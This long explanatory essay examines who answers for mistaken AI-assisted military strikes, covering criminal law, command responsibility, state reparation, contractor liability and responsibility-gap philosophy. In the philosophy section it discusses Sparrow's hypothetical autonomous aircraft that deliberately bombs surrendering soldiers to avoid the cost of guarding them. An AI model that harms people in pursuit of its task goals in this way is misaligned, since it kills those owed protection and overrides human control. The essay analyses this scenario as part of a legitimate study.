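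Now suppose the commander who approved the warehouse strike at 9:00 learns of the bus at 9:10. The approval was innocent, so any crime must lie in the failure to cancel. In a 1983 English case, a man called Miller fell asleep holding a cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally created the danger and then did nothing about it. By the same logic, a commander who has approved a strike has a stronger duty to stop it than a bystander in the same room.

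### Four supervisors and one clinic

Suppose the enemy moved its missiles out of the warehouse a month ago, and a clinic took over the whole building. The software still labels it "missile storage". A supervisor approves the strike and 12 patients die.

If the supervisor had read a report about the clinic that morning and approved the strike anyway to get through the list, this would be a war crime by any of these standards. It would not matter that the software recommended the target or that the supervisor wished the patients no harm. The supervisor would not have to understand how the software works, either. Greipl points out that most people know how to boil water with a kettle but cannot explain how it works.

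Now suppose the supervisor had only seen ambulances in the drone video, thought the building was quite possibly a clinic, and approved the strike without asking anyone. If recklessness is enough for guilt, this could be a war crime, since a phone call might have settled the question. At the ICC it probably would not be, because the supervisor suspected that the building was a clinic but did not know it.

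A commander who approves a long target list can be virtually certain of attacking something unlawful while having only a slight suspicion about each target. If 5 percent of the targets that reach the commander are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a list of 100 contains at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. But the commander can say that each target was 95 percent likely to be lawful, and the rules apply to individual attacks. A prosecutor might argue that approving the list in bulk was itself indiscriminate. The Israeli officers who reportedly relied on Lavender's lists, knowing that it was wrong about one time in ten, would be an obvious test of this argument.

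A supervisor who never opened the folder and clicked "approve" out of habit is harder to convict of a war crime. If the supervisor never considered that the target might be a clinic, that was negligence, which is not enough for a conviction under either treaty. Someone who studies the video and has doubts is therefore in greater legal danger than someone who never plays it. A prosecutor could reply that the supervisor knew what skipping the check might lead to, or that an attack without any effort to identify the target was indiscriminate. Automation bias weakens that reply, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a supervisor who sincerely trusts the software may see no serious risk in skipping the check.

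The last supervisor did everything properly, opening the folder, studying the image and checking its date, but the display gave last week's date to a three-year-old picture. This is a mistake of fact, which excuses the accused under Article 32 of the Rome Statute if it removes the mental element of the crime. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe that an absurd one was honest. American military law also accepts an honest mistake where the crime requires actual knowledge, but for offences based on carelessness the mistake must also be reasonable. The misled supervisor has a defence under both. Anyone who falsified the date to get the clinic hit could still be guilty, because the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through somebody else, even if that person is innocent.

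### Orders and mental illness

A supervisor may be able to plead obedience to orders if a commander ordered a strike on the targets the software recommended, but not if the software's recommendation was all the supervisor had, because a recommendation is not an order. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, obeying an order excuses a war crime only if the accused was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to destroy a building labelled "missile storage" would normally pass this test, but not if it was given after the staff had watched patients walk in.

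The Yugoslav tribunal's stricter statute ruled out superior orders as a defence and let judges consider them only when setting the sentence. American courts-martial accept the defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. An order to approve 80 targets an hour is neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. It may make proper verification impossible, but failing to verify is not in itself a war crime, so a supervisor could reasonably not realise that obeying might lead to one.

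Mental incapacity is a much narrower defence. Article 31 of the Rome Statute requires a mental disease or defect that destroyed the person's capacity to understand what they were doing, to understand that it was unlawful, or to control their conduct. Dominic Ongwen raised this defence at the ICC. The Lord's Resistance Army had abducted him as a child in Uganda, and he later became one of its commanders. The trial judges rejected the defence in 2021 but took his childhood into account when they sentenced him to 25 years. The defence failed again on appeal.

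A supervisor with post-traumatic stress or severe exhaustion would seldom meet that test, because most people in that condition still know that they are approving a strike. The condition is more likely to help by showing that the supervisor was unaware of the risk. If a supervisor was too exhausted to take in the ambulances on the screen, for example, a charge based on recklessness would fail without any special defence. A court that convicted might also impose a lighter sentence.

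### Are honest mistakes a gap in the law?

The misled supervisor is innocent, and the one who never looked may also avoid a war-crimes conviction. In each case, 12 people are dead and possibly nobody is criminally responsible. Lawyers call this an accountability gap, and they disagree on whether AI contributes much to it.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that the gap in criminal responsibility existed before autonomous weapons. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it to be an enemy tank, commits no war crime. Neither does someone who launches a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller thinks autonomous weapons should worry us only if they widen the gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

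Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody can make this comparison cleanly. There are too few statistics on how often people misidentify targets, and a system's accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new war. She also argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate, because people label the training data, the software uses it to nominate targets, and other people approve the nominations. She thinks the speed and scale at which armies use decision-support systems give these systems even greater potential for error than autonomous weapons.

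Their dispute also depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose a staff working without AI approves 100 strikes a day and makes honest mistakes in 10 percent of them, or 10 strikes. With AI, its error rate falls to 5 percent, but it approves 1,000 strikes a day, of which 50 are wrong. The share of strikes that kill civilians by mistake has halved, but the number has grown fivefold. Heller's argument works better if the gap is measured by the share, though the number matters more to the people living near the targets.

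Bo expects the law to pay more attention to omissions and to whether supervisors could foresee the risk, but her earlier work suggests that this would leave many cases uncovered. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) covers both attacks planned with AI support and semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo found that even *dolus eventualis* would be too demanding a standard in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, sees the same problem whenever a human relies on an algorithm.

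Bo also warns that courts could make the opposite mistake and treat supervisors like the pilots who were blamed for some accidents with automated aircraft, even though the automation had taken over much of the control. When she wrote her reply in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system, so it was unclear how judges would rule.

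### Dereliction of duty

National military law can punish carelessness that the law on war crimes does not cover. In the United States, service members commit dereliction of duty if they wilfully or negligently fail to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. The 2019 Manual for Courts-Martial sets a maximum of 18 months' confinement for a negligent dereliction that causes death or grievous injury, and two years for a wilful one. Negligent homicide is a separate offence that requires only a failure to take reasonable care. In Britain, a service member who performs a duty negligently can be imprisoned for up to two years. According to SIPRI, some countries go further and punish certain war crimes even when they are committed negligently.

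These offences fit the supervisor who clicked "approve" without opening the folder. The prosecutor has to prove that the supervisor had a duty and neglected it and, for the more serious forms, that the neglect caused a death, but does not have to prove that the strike was a war crime. The case is simple if standing orders required the supervisor to check the date of every image. If the orders allowed staff to rely on the software's list without examining the data behind it, as Abraham's sources said the Israeli army did, the supervisor can reply that they performed the duty as their superiors defined it. An army that sets no minimum standard of review therefore makes its supervisors harder to prosecute for carelessness as well.

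The accused's superiors also strongly influence whether a dereliction case reaches a court. They can instead choose a reprimand, extra training or removal from a post, and they may have set the pace of work that led to the mistake.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show how this discretion works. Published accounts of both describe people misidentifying a target without using AI.

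On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. According to US Central Command's summary of the investigation (CENTCOM, 2016), the attack resulted from human errors, made worse by failures of process and equipment. The summary also mentions fatigue and a high tempo of operations. The investigators found that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew that the target was a hospital.

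General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, concluded that some of those involved in the hospital strike had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. None of them faced criminal charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reported that one officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two had to retrain. CENTCOM's figures differ only in that five people were ordered out of the country. Médecins Sans Frontières called the punishments "out of proportion" to the damage, according to KUER (2016), an American public radio station.

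CENTCOM said the term war crime is "typically reserved for intentional acts", which legal experts immediately questioned, VICE News reported. CENTCOM's explanation is close to how the ICC reads its own statute, but the Yugoslav tribunal also convicted people for recklessness. By that standard, someone who did not know about the hospital could still be guilty if they recognised a serious risk of hitting the wrong building and fired anyway. CENTCOM's summary does not address whether anyone did so.

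Kunduz also raises the question of whether someone can be criminally responsible for failing to stop a strike. Campbell said in November 2015 that the hospital's staff had reached an American officer by phone at 2:20 am, 12 minutes after the firing began. Headquarters did not understand what was happening until 2:37, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. The officer who took the call knew that a hospital was under attack and so had reason to suspend the strike. To prosecute the officer for not doing so, prosecutors would have to show that the officer had connected the call with the gunship and could have reached its crew in time.

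On 29 August 2021, analysts followed a white car in Kabul for about eight hours, mistakenly believing it belonged to Islamic State. The car belonged to an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and the drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but he thought this was easy to miss in real time. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice, and nobody was punished.

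The Kunduz crew fired at a building that nobody had selected as a target, so it was easy to identify rules they had broken. The staff in Kabul struck the car they meant to strike but were wrong about who was in it. A supervisor who approves a mislabelled target after the usual review makes the same kind of mistake as the Kabul staff and, on that precedent, would probably not be punished.

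## What must commanders, states and companies answer for?

Even when a supervisor goes unpunished for a wrong strike, others may still have to answer for the deaths, though under different rules. The commanders who organised the review can face prosecution, the state they serve can owe reparation, and victims can try to claim damages in court from the companies that supplied the software.

### Answering for a subordinate's crime

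Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that they neither ordered nor took part in. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime and knew or should have known about it. The prosecutor must also show that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, punish or report the crime, and that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

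Effective control means the practical ability to do these things. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) takes this definition from the ICC's 2016 judgment against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The judges looked at signs such as whether a commander could get orders carried out, discipline or replace soldiers, and withdraw troops. In a targeting staff, the officer who runs the night shift and can suspend an analyst may have effective control, while a more senior lawyer may not.

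The appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because they thought the trial judges had expected too much of a commander whose troops were in another country. A comment on ICC Forum points out that which measures are reasonable depends on how much control the superior had and how much they knew. A commander who can see every approval on a screen and block any user's access would find it harder to argue that distance limited what they could do.

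Even a negligent commander is not liable under command responsibility unless a subordinate committed a crime. Spadaro argues that the crime must be complete, including its mental element. If a supervisor knowingly approves a strike on a clinic, a court could also convict a commander who should have known and did nothing. But if an image with the wrong date misled the supervisor, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

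This can lead to odd results. Imagine two commanders who never check how their staff approve targets. The first commander's analyst knowingly labels a clinic as a missile store, and the second's does so through carelessness. The commanders have behaved identically, but only the first risks conviction.

### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Some lawyers would treat an autonomous weapon as a commander's subordinate, so that its errors could make the commander liable. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) defends this idea. As Spadaro recounts their argument, commanders can replace a weapon, withdraw it, and limit its targets, area and hours, much as they can with soldiers. A machine has no intentions, but they think a commander can still be liable for its attack on civilians, because superiors can be liable even when a subordinate has an excuse. For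 example, an officer who sees that a soldier is psychotic and leaves him guarding prisoners may be liable if he kills them, even if the soldier himself is innocent.

Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon they use, including mortars, which nobody calls subordinates. A human subordinate is excused only in exceptional cases, such as insanity, but a machine can never form an intention. A commander also can't discipline a drone or send it to court, and effective control includes the ability to do such things.

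She doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon would achieve any of the purposes of punishment. This goes slightly too far, since deactivating a weapon does stop it from causing more harm, though it won't deter other weapons. Her worry about fairness is harder to answer, because if every error by the weapon counted as a subordinate's crime, commanders could be convicted for failures they could not have foreseen. The proposal would also do little about decision-support systems, because the software only recommends a target and a person approves it.

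Spadaro thinks the existing rule becomes more useful after a first malfunction. If a loitering munition mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher, no one may have committed a crime. But the operator and the commander now know about the fault, and the commander may have to withdraw the weapon until engineers fix it.

Even then, the ICC's standard of virtual certainty would be hard to meet. If tests show that the munition makes this mistake in 2 percent of attacks, an operator who launches it again is far from certain to hit civilians. A court that accepts recklessness could convict the operator, and then the commander for allowing the launch.

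### Thresholds, tempo and staffing

Commanders can also be liable for their own decisions, whether or not a subordinate committed a crime. They shape every attack when they set the minimum confidence score for the software to nominate a target, the number of targets the staff must approve, and the number of people who will check those targets.

Suppose the software nominates 600 buildings at a confidence threshold of 0.9, and 30 of them are wrong. At 0.7 it nominates 1,000, and 130 are wrong. The overall error rate rises from 5 to 13 percent, which a commander might accept for a large offensive, but one in four of the 400 added buildings is wrong. If the staff showed the commander these figures, a prosecutor could use them as evidence that the commander knew the risk.

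The commander could reply that reviewers were supposed to catch the errors, but that defence depends on whether they had time. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and the commander demands 80 targets an hour, the staff needs 20 reviewers. Five reviewers could properly check only 20 of the 80, and a commander who knew this could not honestly claim to have relied on them to catch errors in the other 60.

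To prove a war crime, the prosecutor would still have to link the pace to an unlawful attack and establish the commander's own state of mind. Dereliction of duty is easier to prove, but only if someone has defined the duty.

According to a 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, nobody in Australia has yet done so publicly. The article describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a recommendation from an AI system they did not build and cannot fully audit. It proposes that a second officer approve riskier strikes, that a legal officer ask five set questions, and that units record the model, its confidence score and the checks behind each strike. A commander who personally approves a strike is directly responsible for that decision, though the article presents the problem as one of command responsibility.

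*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders make more of these decisions in advance, through an "advance control directive" modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would study a fast system in slowed-down simulations, then set out what it may do and who is accountable for it. The directive would help a court establish what each person knew, but a commander could also use it to shift blame onto a junior officer.

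### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. It breaches the law of war if its forces fail to take feasible precautions, and a claimant does not have to prove that any individual had a guilty mind. The state must then make reparation, for example by restoring what was lost, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong.

A state can be responsible for failures spread across many people. At Minab, the analyst who reportedly noticed changes at the site, the staff who later reviewed it and the commanders who approved the strike may each have known too little to be guilty of a crime. But a claimant could argue that the armed forces as a whole had the information and could feasibly have used it.

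Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* similarly argues that the direct hit on the school points to a failure to take feasible precautions, which would be a serious breach even if US forces did not know that the building was a school. Amnesty wants individuals prosecuted where there is sufficient evidence against them, and full reparation for the victims and their families. In a statement relayed by the Iranian newspaper Kayhan in *‘Justice Delayed Is Justice Denied’* (2026), UN human rights experts said that describing deaths as accidental does not remove a state's obligations.

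If a military did everything feasible and still hit a school, it would not have breached the duty to take precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can breach the rule of distinction, and if it can't, the state may owe the victims' families nothing.

### Where could the Minab families go?

A state can break the law without any court having the power to judge it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both consent. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over Flight 655, relying on aviation treaties and a 1955 friendship treaty. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability. This came to $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The United States has since withdrawn from the friendship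 treaty, and the aviation treaties would not cover a strike on a school.

Iran is trying national courts instead. An Iranian vice president said in November 2026 that the country had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was relaying Iran's Press TV, which did not name the European countries.

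These cases face serious obstacles. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that American law allows some claims against the federal government but excludes those arising from combat in wartime. European courts normally give foreign states immunity for the acts of their armed forces. In 2012, the International Court of Justice upheld that immunity even for German war crimes in the Second World War.

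Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that a court in Tehran has agreed to hear a claim by the families against the US government, its president and Israeli leaders. The court relied partly on a 2012 Iranian law that allows claims against foreign governments on a reciprocal basis. The defendants did not appear. The families may win a judgment and an official record of the evidence, but they would struggle to collect any money.

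The ICC tries only individuals, so it cannot rule against a state. Iran is considering going to the court, and could accept its jurisdiction without joining it. DAWN, a campaign group, says a declaration backdated to the start of the war would cover every strike on Iranian soil since then. UWE Bristol's *US-Israeli attack against Iran* notes that Ukraine filed a backdated declaration in April 2014. Doing so would be risky for Iran, because the court could also investigate Iranian officials for crimes committed in the country during the same period.

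### Paying for accidents without proof of fault

Even if every court had jurisdiction, many victims of mistaken strikes would have no claim. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. She accepts that criminal law should punish only wilful acts and that states should be responsible only for wrongful ones. Because these limits leave civilians harmed by accident in war without a remedy, she wants separate mechanisms to compensate them.

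Crootof has developed this idea since 2016 under the name "war torts", after the civil wrongs people sue over in domestic courts. The broadest version would make states pay for serious civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war. A family would have to show what happened and which state caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. Space law provides a precedent in a 1972 treaty that makes states liable without fault for damage their space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites crashed there.

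Compensation mostly depends on what a military chooses to offer. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the United States paid $6,000 for each death, a fiftieth of what it had paid for each wage earner killed on Flight 655. Crootof argues that a formal system would give victims recognition as well as money, and that careless leaders could not easily remove the incentive it would give militaries to avoid accidents.

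That reason may not be strong. Airwars has named 157 victims of Minab, 123 of them young children. If the children are counted as non-earners and the other 34 victims as earners, compensation at the 1996 rates would come to about $29 million. That is roughly the price of 14 Tomahawk missiles, so a rich country could treat such payments as an ordinary cost of war. Basing the rates on lost wages would also make compensation for mistakenly hitting a school among the lowest.

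Another objection is that a country defending itself would have to pay for the harm its lawful strikes caused. An enemy could increase those payments by hiding among civilians. Exempting defenders would not easily solve this, since both sides usually claim to be defending themselves. A narrower scheme could cover only strikes on misidentified targets, such as a clinic hit by mistake, because defence never requires them. It would not compensate the families of civilians killed near a real missile store, although their loss is the same.

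In practice, getting states to join would be hard, because those that launch the most strikes would pay the most and could avoid paying by staying out.

### When can victims sue a supplier?

Crootof writes that military contractors are "indemnified from product liability", but American law protects them only under certain conditions. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocks such a claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government of the dangers involved.

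In April 2026, the US Supreme Court refused to widen this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A suicide bomber who worked for a Fluor subcontractor had injured a soldier at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. The court voted six to three to let the soldier's claim against Fluor proceed, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he was suing over.

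The dissenters objected that lawsuits like this would let state courts judge military decisions and could expose sensitive information. Contractors may now rethink their prices and the risks they accept, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Congress could restore broader protection by law.

Suppose the Pentagon tells a software company to take targets from an old database without checking the dates, and the company warns that this could lead to wrong strikes. If the company then builds what the Pentagon specified, it has a good defence. Its defence is weaker if the contract asks for a ranked list but does not mention old records. In *Boyle*, the court gave the example of an order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety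 feature. The court also gave little protection to stock products, which could matter for companies that sell the military an ordinary commercial model.

Without this defence, a company could still win. Plaintiffs would have to prove that it owed the victims a duty of care and that its negligence caused the deaths, even though several people approved the strike. When relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued companies involved in making Aegis, a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because the deaths resulted from combat. It is unclear how much of that ruling survives *Hencely*, in which an American soldier sued a contractor for breaching its instructions.

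A developer's warning can protect the company and make it harder for commanders to say later that they did not know of the risk, but only if it is specific. Commanders already know that software "may make mistakes". If the developer warns them that the software never checks the age of an image, they learn that their staff must check it.

The ICC cannot try companies. It could convict a company's engineer, but only if prosecutors linked the engineer's work to a war crime and proved the required intent and knowledge. A manager could be liable for the engineer's crime as a civilian superior, but only if the manager knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

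### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Crootof writes that the company told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. She finds this claim credible because contractors normally have every reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

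The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" of Claude. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Claude removed from defence systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

Anthropic worried that Claude might make mistakes in an autonomous weapon, while the Pentagon worried that restrictions built into Claude might stop it from working when forces needed it.

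Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside, ruling that the law behind it covered sabotage by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract in good faith. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive.

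The majority also found enough evidence that the restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The designation remained in force after the ruling, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

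Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was accurate enough for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has a reasonable concern about control, because an operation may fail if the commander cannot predict when software will refuse a task. Voters also have no say in the limits a private company sets. But permission for "all lawful use" offers little reassurance if the software's errors could make an attack unlawful, and a developer may know more about those errors than its customer.

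The dispute changed little for people who supervise decision-support systems, since Anthropic's limit on weapons did not cover target lists that a person approves. But it could matter if officials who had received the company's warning later put Claude in an autonomous weapon that killed civilians, because they could hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

### Who can be held to what

The table sets out the main routes to accountability for a wrong strike, including Crootof's proposal, which is not yet law.

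| Who | For what | Which body | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A war crime through their own approval or failure to stop a strike | National or military court, or the ICC if it has jurisdiction | An unlawful attack, the supervisor's part in it, and intent and knowledge; some courts accept recklessness |
| Commander | A subordinate's war crime | The same courts | A complete crime by a subordinate, effective control, actual or expected knowledge, and a failure to act that led to the crime |
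| Commander | Their own decisions on thresholds, tempo or staffing | The same courts for a war crime; a military court for dereliction | For a war crime, a link to an unlawful attack and the required state of mind; for dereliction, a duty and its neglect |
| State | A breach of the law of war | The International Court of Justice or another body, if both states consent | A breach by its forces, but no individual's guilt |
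| State, under Crootof's proposal | Accidental harm to civilians | A new compensation body | The harm and which state caused it, but no fault |
| Company | Damages for negligence or a defective product | National civil court | A duty of care, a breach or defect, and causation; the company may have a contractor defence |
| Company employee | A war crime | National court, or the ICC if it has jurisdiction | A link between their work and the crime, and the required state of mind |

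## Is it fair to blame the supervisor?

A court can decide only whether a supervisor broke a rule it has the power to enforce, which is a different question from whether the supervisor deserves blame. Someone who approves strikes without opening the target folder may escape a war-crimes conviction and still have behaved badly, and a commander can lose a career over a strike that nobody could have known was wrong.

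The blame a supervisor deserves can also differ from the blame others assign them and the blame they feel. An analyst who did everything right may feel guilty for years, while newspapers may blame a general who had never heard of the target. Experiments can measure how responsible people feel and how responsible others hold them, but they cannot show how much blame anyone deserves.

### Knowledge and control

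People normally deserve blame for an action only if they had knowledge and control. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) specifies that they must know the particular facts surrounding their action, be able to decide freely, and be able to choose between suitable alternatives.

AI-assisted targeting can weaken both conditions. Suppose a supervisor approves a strike on a warehouse after a clinic has taken over the building, and 12 patients die. The screen showed the label "missile storage" but not that the label came from a three-year-old database entry, so the supervisor lacked the most important fact. The supervisor had the power to reject the target, but at 80 targets an hour, had only 45 seconds to find a reason to do so.

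Ignorance is a poor excuse if it is the person's own fault. Devitt (2022), in a chapter on civilian harm, writes that badly informed people are not blameworthy unless they kept themselves from being informed. In 1983, the philosopher Holly Smith gave the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he has not read a recent study. He means well and knows no better when he treats the baby, so any fault lies in his earlier failure to read the study. A supervisor is in the doctor's position if they skipped the training on old records, but not if their commander cancelled it.

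Supervisors who know little about a target usually know how little they have checked, and someone with 45 seconds per target must know it. They have a good excuse for not knowing about the clinic but a weaker one for approving a strike on so little evidence, at least if they could have complained, slowed down or refused. How much weaker depends on the consequences they would have faced for refusing and whether refusing would have changed anything. A junior officer with a reject button has less control than it seems if they expect to be replaced within the hour by someone who will approve the whole list.

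### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that using advanced machines can lead to harms for which someone ought to answer but nobody meets these conditions for blame. Such a harm is called a responsibility gap.

Matthias introduced the term in an argument about machines in general. He argues that the maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the user through the manual, which sets out what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. This assumes that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it. Matthias then argues that neither the maker nor the user has enough control over a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither can predict its behavior. He adds that a human supervisor cannot make up for this if the machine has better information or works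 too fast to follow. He concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what these machines do.

Matthias's examples are mostly harmless. In one, the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have foreseen this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. Matthias doesn't want to ban such machines. He thinks society will not give them up and must find some other way to deal with the responsibility gap.

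Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a stricter conclusion about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. His argument about who should answer for the deaths has five steps:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow thinks we owe this even to enemies, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.
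2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risk. The more autonomous the machine is, the less they could have predicted or controlled its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own targets, because the commander's orders influenced the choice without determining it.
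4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. Since nobody can justly answer for the deaths, using the weapon is unethical.

Sparrow allows for occasional accidents in which nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible. He also accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were more like long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His argument applies fully only to machines much more independent than a loitering munition with a library of radar signals.

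Sparrow's argument applies less strongly to decision-support systems. He thinks that requiring human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, although he expects the pace of combat to eventually force people out of the decision. But he also describes a fighter pilot who acts on icons that an AI has marked as friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icons are wrong. The supervisor who is given a "missile storage" label is in much the same position.

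Matthias's premise about learning applies less well to this supervisor. If engineers leave an image-recognition model unchanged after training, they can test it before anyone uses it, and it won't alter its own rules during a war. His premise about supervision applies much better, since the software may have combined dozens of sources that the supervisor has no time to open. But in the published accounts of Minab, the supervisors were also badly informed because people had failed to correct a database. That failure had nothing to do with machine learning, and an army that kept its records on paper could also produce something very like a responsibility gap.

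### Replies to the gap argument

One reply rejects the premise that people must be able to predict what a machine will do to be responsible for it. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, Leveringhaus (2022) argues that those who deploy an autonomous weapon know it may behave in unforeseen ways and choose to impose that risk on civilians. If tests show that a munition misidentifies its target in 2 percent of attacks, a commander who launches 200 attacks should expect about four errors, even without knowing which attacks will go wrong. Matthias rejects such statistics because they cannot guarantee that a particular machine will work, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without that guarantee. Drunk drivers, for example, are responsible for the risk they impose even though they cannot predict whom they will hit.

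Leveringhaus recognises that this reply has a limit, because imposing a risk can be reasonable. If the commander's alternative was an artillery barrage that would have killed more civilians, launching the munitions may have been the right decision. In that case the commander does not deserve blame for the four mistakes, and perhaps nobody else does either. On this view, someone is to blame if the deployment was reckless, and otherwise we should regard the deaths like those from a stray shell.

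Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, dispute the premise that a commander cannot justly be held responsible for something outside their control. They propose that a person could agree beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of high office. Ministers follow a similar custom when they resign over failures in their departments that they knew nothing about.

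If an office-holder agreed to take the blame, victims' families would have somebody to hold to account, and the office-holder would have good reason to keep badly tested weapons out of service. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person deserve it, any more than agreeing to go to prison for a friend makes someone guilty of the friend's crime. The arrangement also requires a free choice. A general can turn down a post, but a 24-year-old analyst ordered to a targeting cell usually can't, and gets little prestige for going.

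Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine in turn and rules out each. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, objects to this approach and argues that the military chain of command distributes responsibility among its members. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, also denies that there is a gap in moral responsibility, though he allows that there may be one in legal responsibility. In his example, a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, a drone crew studies the video, its commander gives the order and an operator fires. They kill the man together, and Miller holds them jointly responsible.

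If the man had been a farmer mending a pipe, they would share responsibility for that too. Joint responsibility is useful here because it does not have to be divided among the people who share it. Each of ten reviewers can be seriously at fault for a careless approval, even though the other nine also approved. But adding people does not create fault where each behaved reasonably. If the soldier's report, the video and the commander's questions were all as good as anyone could expect, the people involved jointly made a tragic mistake.

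Miller is also more confident in supervisors than the evidence justifies. He writes that analysts "ought to be able to be trained to resist" relying too much on the software. Even the West Point cadets, who resisted better than civilians, sometimes followed wrong advice. Analysts may deserve less blame for errors that good training would not have prevented.

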